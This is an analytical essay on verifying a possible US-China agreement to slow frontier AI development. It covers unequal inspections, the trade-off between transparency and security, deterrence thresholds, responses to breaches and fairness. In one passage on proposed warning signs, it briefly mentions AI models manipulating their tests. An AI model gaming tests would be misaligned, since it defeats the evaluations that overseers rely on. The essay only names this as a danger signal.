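Giving inspectors the same access in two countries rarely provides equal assurance that both are complying. Suppose each country has 100 declared sites, one of which is cheating, and inspectors visit 50 sites in each at random. If they always notice the violation when they visit the cheating site, they have a 50% chance of finding it. If journalists and whistleblowers have a 40% chance of exposing it in the first country and a 10% chance in the second, the overall chance of detection is 70% in the first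 and 55% in the second. To reach 70% in the second country, inspectors would have to visit 67 sites there. Its government could fairly complain that it had to accept 17 more visits than its rival, and the rival could reply that it was only asking for the same confidence that cheating would be detected.

Parties have accepted unequal numbers of inspection sites before. In the first round of INF inspections, the Americans could visit about four times as many sites as the Soviets could. War on the Rocks argues that negotiators should reconsider several assumptions, including the belief that arms control must preserve parity and symmetry.

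### What inspectors learn besides compliance

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a transparency-security trade-off. Inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that weaken the host. In the paper's model, one state might secretly arm and a rival monitors it. An agreement between them has to let the rival see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it threatens the monitored state's security.

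The transparency requirement is that the rival must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating doesn't pay, as in the prisoner's dilemma at the beginning. The security requirement is that the rival must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by arming faster, than keep the agreement. A host that expects to be exploited will refuse to open up. In simplified form, the security requirement is:

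what the rival could get by exploiting what it learned + what the host could get by shutting out the inspectors and arming ≤ everything the two have to share

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the two states have 100 points to share. The host could get 45 by shutting out the inspectors and arming, and the rival could get 40 by arming without any inside knowledge. An arms race would waste the other 15. National intelligence alone gives the rival a 20% chance of detecting a violation, but the rival needs 60%. Each increase of ten percentage points also gives the rival information it could exploit, worth 2 points at a site with few other secrets and 5 points at a site with many.

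| | Few other secrets | Many other secrets |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival could get at 60% detection | 48 | 60 |
| What the host could get | 45 | 45 |
| Sum | 93 | 105 |
| Highest chance of detection that both could accept | 95% | 50% |

An agreement is possible at the first site. At the second, the host can't safely allow more than 50%, which is too little for the rival. The two sides therefore race, even though both would be better off with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman prove that without the trade-off, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the host could open up until the rival was satisfied.

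They find the trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction looked like evidence of hidden weapons and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained inferior. The powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

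Iraq is a poor comparison for China, whose government has much less reason to fear that inspections will lead to its overthrow. But the trade-off could be worse for AI than for missiles, because inspectors might need to read the same training methods that a rival wants. An agreement that limited compute would make those methods even more valuable, because better methods would be one of the few legal ways left to improve a model. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examined.

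### Open and closed countries

Coe and Vaynman compare two hypothetical countries. The first has a free press, and civilian firms with no security role own the sites to be inspected. In the second, the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. Inspections would reveal much more in the second country, because outsiders know so little about it to begin with. Besides weapons, inspectors might learn about the state of the economy, corruption or dissent in the army.

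The United States resembles the first state and China the second, though neither fits perfectly. Reporters Without Borders ranked the United States 57th and China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. The Chinese government can therefore learn a good deal about American labs from newspapers, company filings and the labs' own employees. The American government must rely much more on intelligence and would have more reason to ask for visits.

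The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection, alongside software and hardware, as a way to verify developers' claims. A treaty clause protecting whistleblowers would be much more useful in the United States than in China. California already protects employees of frontier AI companies who report certain serious risks. In 2023 China widened its definition of espionage to cover any documents or data related to national security, so a Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a hidden cluster would be at great risk of prosecution. An American who revealed a classified project could also go to prison, but most American AI research isn't classified.

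American labs probably have more to lose commercially from inspections, because they are ahead and keep their best models' weights and most of their methods secret, while many Chinese labs publish their weights. China probably has more state secrets at stake, including how many smuggled chips it has and where they are. So each government can sincerely believe that identical inspections would favour the other.

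The line between commercial and military sites is also unclear in both countries. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that may want to limit a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. The Asia Society reports that since April 2024 American nuclear weapons officials have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. An American company might therefore have its own reasons to keep Chinese inspectors out of certain rooms.

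### Labs, chips and published models

*As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Chinese models must pass a government safety and content review before release, although the rules don't cover later changes. American developers voluntarily let the government test their models. An executive order of June 2026 encourages, but doesn't require, them to provide up to 30 days of access before release.

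The Chinese government could probably order its labs to admit inspectors sooner than the American government could. But a government that can order a lab to open its doors can also order it to hide something, so American inspectors would have less reason to believe the lab's staff. Chinese inspectors in America would instead face a company that goes to court to keep them out, even though its government wants to let them in.

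Checks also burden small labs more relative to their size. Assigning 20 engineers to answer inspectors' questions would take up 1% of a staff of 2,000 but 10% of a staff of 200. The most advanced American work is concentrated in a few very rich companies, while a larger number of Chinese labs compete with much less compute. An agreement could reduce this burden by exempting labs below a certain amount of compute or by paying their compliance costs.

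Data centres in third countries create another inequality. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei asked Washington in a September essay to crack down on remote access to data centres outside China. If a Chinese lab rents chips from an American cloud company in Malaysia, Washington can demand the company's records. Beijing has no comparable power over the companies that supply American labs. Inspectors would also need Malaysia's permission, which an agreement between the United States and China wouldn't oblige it to give.

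American officials can also consult Nvidia's sales records and stop further sales if they suspect cheating. As China makes more of its own chips, this advantage will shrink and the United States will need to rely more on inspections there.

An agreement can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), and developers had made more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Outsiders can examine these models on their own computers, so an inspector would learn less from seeing them in a Chinese lab. But Anthropic could easily follow a rule requiring labs to track who uses their models, because it runs its models on servers it controls, while Alibaba couldn't apply that rule to models it has already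 released. A ban on publishing new weights would also hurt Chinese labs much more than American ones.

### Chinese and American objections

Chinese critics have mostly objected to the slowdown itself and said less about inspectors. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told the paper that both American executives and politicians see AI as the key to preserving US hegemony.

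Two days later, Global Times pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while still buying compute, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued in the same article that audits and safety tests would slow competitors more than the leaders, who can easily absorb the cost.

How fair the checks are depends on the agreement. Amodei combined his proposal with a request to keep advanced chips from China, so his critics have good reason to think his plan would preserve the American lead. But a common capability ceiling would let China catch up. The complaint about Anthropic's conduct was stronger in September than it is now, because the company has delayed a training run, though only by about six weeks. Liu's point about costs also applies to small American labs, and exemptions could largely resolve it.

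Not everyone in China sees the danger as equally urgent. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu argued in September that Chinese labs can't yet see the risks American labs report and should speed up. Someone who thinks the danger faces only the leaders will see little reason to let in foreign inspectors on account of it. In February, the state newspaper China Daily had argued that it was better to slow down a bit for safety, but that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

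Some Chinese scholars are already working on verification with Western colleagues, as in Shih and colleagues' paper, which explores the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries, including joint research on checking methods that both could trust. Others are more cautious. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term, and that verification problems and distrust make arms control talks even harder. He recommends starting with less sensitive subjects. In July Xi called for "technological monitoring" and early warning to prevent a loss of control over AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026),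 but he didn't say that foreigners should do the monitoring.

The main American worry is that China would hide violations. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that if Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, Americans "can't just take their word for it". He thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now and prefers talks in which each side can judge how well the other understands the risks. Americans could use such talks to judge whether Chinese officials had thought seriously about a danger, but not to find an undeclared data centre.

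Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. But Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't require shared aims, because a state that wants to cheat has no reason to try if monitoring would detect it quickly enough. Trachtenberg's argument is more convincing where monitoring is weak, as it still is for much of what happens inside a data centre.

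The United States also has secrets to protect. Its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives the inspected country no such right. China could reasonably ask whether an AI agreement would contain the same exception, and which countries could use it.

Some Americans also doubt that Chinese regulators could enforce an agreement, even if their government meant to keep it. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on a proposed treaty from China's perspective, concedes that regulators there can lack the independence or power to uphold even national law. But it notes that the IAEA inspects nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies that answer to ministries led by the Communist Party. China chose which civilian sites to offer for these inspections, so they provide little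 evidence about whether it would admit inspectors to sites the army also uses.

### A commercial campus and a site shared with the army

Suppose an agreement bans unapproved training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors have to check two sites. An American company runs a campus with 100,000 chips, which it uses to serve customers and train models. A Chinese company has a site with 20,000 chips in five halls of equal size, and the army uses one of the halls.

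If each side had an equal quota of, say, five visits a year, Chinese inspectors could see the whole American campus, while American inspectors would be kept out of the Chinese army's hall every time. Doubling the quota wouldn't help, because the hall would still be closed to them. The American company would give up more commercial secrets, and its government would get less assurance in return.

With managed access, the army could cover its racks and let inspectors count them, as Russian and American hosts covered their warheads. Inspectors would then know that the hall contained 4,000 chips, but not what the chips were doing. At the training speed assumed earlier, 4,000 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. All 20,000 chips working together would need less than five months, so inspectors would also have to check that no fast cable connected the army's hall to the other four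 halls.

The count would therefore do much to verify this agreement, at least until better algorithms made 4,000 chips more dangerous. It would be nearly useless for verifying MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since the army could break that limit in about a week. The count also wouldn't show whether the army was using AI agents for research.

The American company could have the same right to keep 4,000 chips covered, perhaps for classified work. That would be 4% of the chips on its campus, compared with 20% at the Chinese site, but equal numbers make more sense than equal percentages because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden.

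Inspectors from third countries could enter the hall without reporting everything they saw to Washington. In the earlier example, the rival gained 5 points of exploitable knowledge for every 10 points of detection at a site with many secrets. If neutral inspectors passed on only half of that knowledge, the sum would fall from 105 to 95 and an agreement would become possible.

Finding inspectors who know enough about AI and whom both governments trust is difficult. China launched its own international AI organisation in July with 29 founding members, including Russia but not the United States, Britain or the European Union. Brazil and Indonesia also joined, and inspectors from those countries might be acceptable to both sides, but most people who have trained frontier models work in the United States or China. China's army might also suspect that any foreign inspector could be working for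 American intelligence.

Sensors could replace some visits. A meter on the hall's power supply might reveal a large training run without anyone going inside. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier, because the same information can give the other side a military advantage. If the army's chips suddenly ran all night, American intelligence might conclude that the army was preparing an operation.

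The parties could reduce this risk by keeping the readings in a sealed box at the site, which would report only once a month whether it had detected a large training run. The delay would matter little for a violation that took two years, but quite a lot for one that took a week. Amodo notes that some verification tools can check many rules and others only a single claim. For the army's hall, a tool that could check only one claim would be better because it would reveal less.

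The two sides would be using different checks if the Americans relied on covered racks and a sealed meter while the Chinese inspected job records at the American company's campus. But both might be about equally confident that no training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The American company would have to accept the more intrusive checks, so it might want compensation from its own government.

Side payments between the two countries may not be enough to win the army over. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the rival can already reward the host for complying, and the trade-off can still prevent an agreement. With the earlier numbers, the two sides need at least 105 points between them to keep the agreement, but have only 100 to share. If the United States gave China 10 points, the total would still be 100, and the United States would be more tempted to exploit what its inspectors had learned.

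Compensating one side helps only if that side gains more than the other loses. If China gained 10 points from access to American chips and the United States lost 4, the two would have 106 points to share, just enough for an agreement. But if the agreement collapsed, China would keep any chips it had already received, which would make racing more attractive. Letting China rent computing time in a third country would be safer, because the provider could cut it off, but this is the kind of remote access that Amodei wants to restrict.

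Sheehan rejects such bargains. He argues that a government that improves safety only as a concession won't do it properly, and that the United States should walk away if looser chip controls are all China wants. His argument is persuasive for safety research, which depends on sincere effort, but less so for admitting inspectors, because Washington could easily see whether China had let them in.

The best solution for this site may be to move the army's 4,000 chips elsewhere. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where possible. With only commercial work left in the five halls, American inspectors could check them much as Chinese inspectors checked the campus. The parties would still have to count the army's chips at their new location, but a visit there would no longer hold up the inspection of the other 16,000.

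## When an uneven agreement is still obeyed

Unequal checks, such as covered racks for an army and open job records for a company, may come with unequal limits too. A common objection is that such an agreement can't last. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Unequal measures give one party a worse deal than the other.
2. The party with the worse deal would gain by cheating.
3. A party that would gain by cheating will cheat.
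4. Once one party cheats, the other stops complying too.

Unequal measures often give one party a worse deal, although they can also even out unequal burdens, as the naval powers tried to do in 1922. The party with the worse deal won't necessarily gain by cheating. If an agreement is worth 3 points to China and 5 to the United States, and a race is worth 2 to each, China has the worse deal but still loses a point if the agreement collapses. A party that could gain by cheating is less likely to cheat if it has a high chance of getting caught. One violation doesn't have to end an agreement, either. The United States first complained about a banned Russian missile in 2013 and stayed in the INF Treaty until 2019.

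### How likely detection must be

Suppose that undetected cheating gains a party G and detected cheating loses it L, both compared with complying. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Cheating doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G/(G + L)

In the prisoner's dilemma at the beginning, a cheat gained one point if undetected and lost one if caught, so the threshold was one half. Two parties to the same agreement can have very different thresholds:

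| | Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if detected (L) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Party B | 9 | 3 | 75% |

If identical checks catch 60% of violations on each side, A would lose 2 points on average by cheating, while B would gain 1.8, so the checks would deter only A. The combined system described earlier, which caught 77% of cheating sites, would deter both, though B only barely. The parties could also keep the 60% checks and either halve B's possible gain from cheating or double its loss if caught, so that B would no longer gain on average by cheating.

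In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) works out a fuller version for a joint pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the main example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 points to each country. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't answer it and 1 if the rival finds out in time and resumes the race. G is therefore 0.7, L is 1.5 and the threshold is 32%.

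This assumes that each country would win half the strategic control in a race. The follower's threshold is 38% if the leader would win 55%, and 43% if the leader would win 60%. Worse prospects make the follower harder to deter, but better monitoring could compensate.

Some kinds of inequality make the pause easier to keep. In the main example, the follower depends heavily on ideas that spread from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for. These results depend on invented payoffs, and Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it reveals.

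### What the calculation leaves out

Governments act on what they believe about p, G and L, which can be wrong. If the checks catch 60% of violations but A thinks they catch 30%, A will cheat and probably get caught. Inspectors therefore have a reason to show how much they can detect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), a mathematical study of inspectors with a limited number of visits, finds that an inspector who can commit to a random plan can get the other side to obey the rules as long as inspections remain. If an annual quota ran out in October, a party could cheat until January without risking an inspection.

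An honest party may also break an agreement because it wrongly thinks its rival already has. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state would break an agreement not to build superintelligence only if it believed another state was breaking it. They call the race a trust dilemma, which is another name for the assurance game. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is much worse than complying even if nobody notices, so G is negative and there is no temptation to deter. With these payoffs, a country needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival is complying for compliance to be the better choice, and they accordingly argue that verification doesn't have to be extremely reliable.

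Their numbers reflect their view that a race would risk war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy at home. A government more afraid of falling behind for good would use different numbers. In another of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. Verification could change their minds by lowering the chance that China will build one to below 10%. If they also believed that a secret lead would be permanent, G would be very large. With a G of 97 and an L of 3, inspectors would have to catch 97% of violations.

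Repeated dealings usually help, because a party that gets caught also loses the future benefits of the agreement. If those benefits are worth 2 points a year and G is 4, then with three years left, L is 6 and the threshold is 40%. With six months left, L is 1 and the threshold is 80%. An agreement with a fixed end date therefore needs stronger checks as that date approaches, unless both sides expect to renew it.

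Gan also finds that a pause becomes harder to enforce over time, but for a different reason. Because countries keep adding chips during the pause, the time a secret project would need to overtake the leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. In the main example, deterrence becomes too expensive after about 19 months. The countries could extend that to almost 32 months by halving the cost of monitoring, or to more than 25 by committing to equal amounts of safety research and verifying it.

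Finally, a lab or an army may gain from cheating even if its country as a whole loses, and sanctions on the country won't deter the lab unless the government passes the cost on to it. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Leicht points out that if even one major developer doesn't slow down, almost as much risk remains as if none did.

### Finding violations that matter in time

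During the Cold War, American officials accepted less than certainty in verifying arms control treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification calls total certainty unobtainable and adds that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. Some people who demand perfect verification of an AI slowdown may likewise oppose any slowdown.

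The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* objected that the Soviet Union had not been deterred from violations, many of which did matter militarily. Its examples include missile-tracking radars. The best-known, near Krasnoyarsk, supports both sides. Monitoring did not deter the Soviet Union from building it, but American satellites spotted it in 1983, before it could operate. The United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Soviet leaders denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down, as the United States wanted.

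An AI agreement could fail in the opposite way, by making cheating unprofitable without meeting the "effective" standard. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Catching 90% of such attempts within a year would take about six times as much monitoring. The most monitoring that either country would pay for would catch about 49%. A cautious defence ministry might therefore reject an agreement that both sides could be expected to keep, given their incentives.

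The meaning of "in time" also changes during a pause. In the same example, finding a secret project ten months after it begins is soon enough if it begins at the start of the pause, but too late if it begins a year later.

Negotiators also have to decide how large a violation must be to matter. The unexplained job in the earlier inspection used only about 0.03% of the compute allowed under a 10²⁶ FLOP limit, so failing to explain it wouldn't make an agreement with that limit ineffective. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40 such jobs would provide enough compute to train a forbidden model.

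### Honest mistakes and deliberate breaches

A violation can also be an accident. Chayes and Chayes (1993), the best-known defenders of the management view, argue in *On compliance* that states break treaties mostly because the text is ambiguous, they lack the means to carry it out, or new policies take time to work. On this view, help and clarification are more useful than punishment. Chayes and Chayes also argue that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, so the claims that states usually comply and that they cheat whenever it suits them are competing assumptions rather than findings.

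The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with the enforcement view, arguing that high compliance proves little because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. The more an agreement requires, the more a party can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment has to be. The management view's three explanations for noncompliance also don't always fit. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe was clear and gave the parties enough time to meet their obligations, but some still failed to.

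An AI slowdown would produce plenty of honest mistakes. Labs could disagree in good faith about which models have "significantly greater capabilities", and a government may not know where its companies' smuggled chips are. But a slowdown would also require labs to put off some of their most valuable work, and Downs and his colleagues thought punishment was necessary to enforce demands of that kind.

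Katzke and Futerman argue that governments have little wish to race, in which case clarification might be enough. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has acted as if it agreed. Leicht and Singer note that Trump has shown no interest in pacing and that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position may change as its companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

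### What to do about a breach

Research on verifying AI agreements often does not address what to do after detecting a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this question open. Baker and colleagues list enforcement and ambiguous findings among the broader challenges, though they think these may be manageable. For studying past treaty violations, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a defence think tank, lists responses ranging from inaction and renegotiation to sanctions, a retaliatory breach and military action.

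Asking for clarification is the easiest response, and the best one to an honest mistake, but it achieves little if the violator denies everything. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) describes years of meetings about the suspected missile, including a 2016 meeting of the treaty's commission for such disputes. The meetings made little progress because Russia kept denying the violation. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the end of inspections in 2001 had left the treaty vulnerable to cheating. The dispute lasted six years, long enough for an AI lab with a 180-day cycle to produce 12 generations of models. An AI agreement would need short deadlines for answering questions, and inspections that continue as long as the limits do.

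A stronger response is matched suspension. If one party's lab exceeds a training limit by 10²⁵ FLOP, the other party may exceed it by the same amount until the violator returns to the limit. This reduces what the violator can gain while keeping the rest of the agreement in force.

Fast detection is essential here. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that rely only on verification, which either side could break suddenly. The other side could respond just as suddenly, so the incentive to break the agreement depends on how much a head start improves the first mover's chance of winning. If detection were nearly instant, a secret breach would be worthwhile only if a lead of perhaps a few hours could be decisive.

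The threat to resume racing also has to be credible. Gan shows that a country will carry it out only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and danger. If a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower advance than race. Its threat would not be credible for about the first six months of the pause, until safety research had made a race less dangerous. People who think AI is extremely dangerous therefore have the most reason to want a penalty other than resuming the race.

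Withdrawal is a poor penalty because it also frees the violator. The Congressional Research Service noted that, during the INF dispute, several analysts warned that leaving arms control agreements could harm American security by removing all constraints on Russia's nuclear forces. A party can also suspend an agreement over an unrelated issue, as Russia did with New START. One advantage of trade restrictions is that a government can impose them without training any models itself.

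### Threatening to hold back China's AI

In October 2026 the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed using such pressure to get an agreement in the first place. They argue in the Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual one. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests an offer as well as a threat. If China agreed to slow down, Washington would presumably lift measures that hold back Chinese AI, such as export controls on chips.

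Goldstein and Salib took a softer position in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They argued that the rational American response was to collaborate, since a Chinese model had matched recent American ones.

The threat could also help keep an agreement in force. Suppose Washington would respond to a breach by throttling, and Party B from the earlier table would lose 6 points as a result. B's loss if detected rises from 3 to 9, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 75% to 50%. But this works only if Washington lifts the restrictions while China complies. If the chip controls stay in place either way, China can't lose access to chips by cheating.

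Recent trade disputes give reasons to doubt that the threat would work. China can make threats of its own. In 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, then agreed to lift its new controls in exchange for Chinese licences for rare earths. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both sides' measures as mere bargaining chips.

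Washington may also hesitate to carry out its threats. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding off on new controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the trade truce. A government that tolerated espionage to protect a truce might tolerate a hidden cluster too. American policy is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and compute, and considers a middle path more likely. On that path, Beijing would find it hard to predict the penalty for a breach.

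The Carnegie Endowment (2026) objects to the bargain itself, saying that any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments should be rejected, as it was in 2024. A threat of throttling could also strengthen the Chinese suspicion that Americans want a slowdown to contain China. The threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it would also give China a good reason to build its own chips faster, which would make the threat less effective.

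### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman's proposal depends less on American pressure. She used to head Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules in that field. She accepts that Washington and Beijing won't soon agree on surveillance, censorship or military uses of AI. But she thinks they could still agree on which catastrophes to avoid, because neither benefits from losing control of its AI systems.

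Wagman would have the parties agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. These could include AI doing much more of the research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in compute use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the parties would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible. She wants the chance of detecting cheating to be high enough, and the loss from being caught large enough, that compliance is the rational choice, which is the condition p ≥ G/(G + L).

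If one AI superpower broke the agreement, most of the penalty would probably have to come from the other, because no outside body could easily blacklist either of them. FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat business with those countries as riskier. This puts a lot of pressure on small countries but much less on large ones. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for rules on identifying who owns companies, but never put it on a list.

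The warning signs would also affect the parties unequally. The leader would probably show them first and have to slow down while the follower carried on, much as under a capability ceiling. Much of the evidence would come from inside the labs, so a lab that honestly reported a worrying test result would trigger its own slowdown. Inspectors could detect a jump in compute use without the lab's help, but would find it much harder to discover that a model had started manipulating its tests.

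Some Americans doubt that China would sign and keep a serious agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and abide by robust commitments on AI safety as low. Wagman's pact deals well with the worry about compliance, since it assumes that each side will cheat if it can get away with it, but it is less helpful if Beijing won't sign. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two governments begin by finding a way to define urgent safety concerns, which would at least be a step towards an agreed list of warning signs.

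### Iran complied and the United States left

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was more unequal than anything the United States and China are likely to sign. Iran accepted strict limits and intrusive inspections, and in return the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union gave it relief from sanctions. Iran had to cut its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg, enrich to no more than 3.67% and remove about two thirds of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

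The deal also had strong enforcement. If one of the other participants complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran from the sanctions by themselves.

Although the deal's terms were harder on Iran, Iran was not the first to break it. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, and the Trump administration certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017. The United States left anyway in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Trump objected that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region, and that important limits would expire. Barack Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could leave without asking Congress.

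Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. From 2019 it exceeded them in steps, mostly 60 days apart, and described these steps as reversible. This was a kind of matched suspension, but it didn't bring back the sanctions relief. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

The compliance condition applies to secret cheating, so it can't explain the American withdrawal. A party that leaves openly doesn't care about the chance of detection. It only compares staying with leaving, and a new government may judge that very differently from the one that signed. China would therefore have to ask whether a slowdown agreed with one president would last under the next, however good the inspections were.

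The parties could make leaving slower and less attractive by spreading the benefits over several years instead of granting them at the start, and by requiring a year's notice during which all declared chips stay under the agreed limits and monitoring. Ratification by the US Senate would help a little, although Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty, which had it. A government determined to leave could ignore the notice period, but it would then be openly breaking the agreement, and the inspectors already in its data centres could tell the other side within days.

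## When an uneven agreement is seen as legitimate

An agreement is legitimate when the people and governments it affects accept somebody's authority to make and apply its rules. This is different from compliance, which concerns what the parties do. Trump rejected the Iran nuclear deal even while his administration certified that Iran was complying with it. Fear of trade restrictions might lead China to obey a slowdown it considered unjust. Another government might sincerely endorse the same slowdown but break it because it couldn't control its own army.

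People may accept an authority because its procedures are fair, because it distributes burdens fairly or because it gets good results. An agreement that the United States and China drafted in secret could prevent a catastrophe and distribute the burdens fairly, but Brazil would have no say in it. A conference of all governments would include Brazil but might produce limits too weak to reduce any danger.

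### Grounds for unequal obligations

A useful test of an unequal rule is whether each party would still accept the reason for it if they swapped places. The table applies four possible reasons to four parties.

| Party | Greater capability | Greater risk created | Greater ability to pay | Past advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | Slows first | Admits more inspectors | Pays most of the cost | Gives up part of its lead |
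| Smaller lab | Slows on reaching the same level | Gets extra checks only for unusually risky work | Pays little | Can ask for time to catch up |
| China | Slows later if it is still behind | Gets the same checks as the US for equally dangerous models | Pays a substantial share | Can cite years of American chip controls |
| Country with no frontier lab | Has nothing to slow | Admits inspectors to large data centres on its territory | Pays little or nothing | Can ask for access to chips and safe models |

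Basing obligations on capability passes the swap test fairly well, because new dangers will usually appear first in the leader's models, and a follower that overtook the leader would take over its obligations. But leaders can also use their capability to claim a privilege, arguing that they should stay ahead because they are the most careful, a claim their rivals have little reason to trust.

Basing obligations on risk would be closer to the purpose of a slowdown. A lab with a weaker model and poor security may be more dangerous than the leader, and a lab that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. But if obligations depended on reported risk, they would penalise labs that report honestly, as Wagman's warning signs could. It would be better to tie obligations to things inspectors can check, such as security or how long agents work without supervision.

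A country's ability to pay can justify charging it more for verification, but not requiring it to develop AI more slowly. Belfield expects organisations with more compute to be better able to cope with regulation, which is one reason to exempt developers below a compute threshold. In the earlier example, inspectors at 12 labs cost $360 million a year. If the United States and China split this equally, each would pay $180 million. If they paid in proportion to their estimated 2025 shares of AI supercomputing, the United States would pay $300 million and China $60 million. Both could afford either amount, so the choice matters mostly because a country that pays more may expect more influence over the inspectors.

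The two sides can disagree about whether a past advantage justifies stricter terms for the leader. The 1992 UN climate convention states that rich countries should act first and that they produced most past emissions. A Chinese negotiator could similarly argue that American labs should slow down first, because they grew without limits while American export controls held Chinese labs back. An American lab could reply that it earned its lead. Neither argument makes AI safer, and letting a follower catch up as compensation would put two labs at a dangerous level instead of one.

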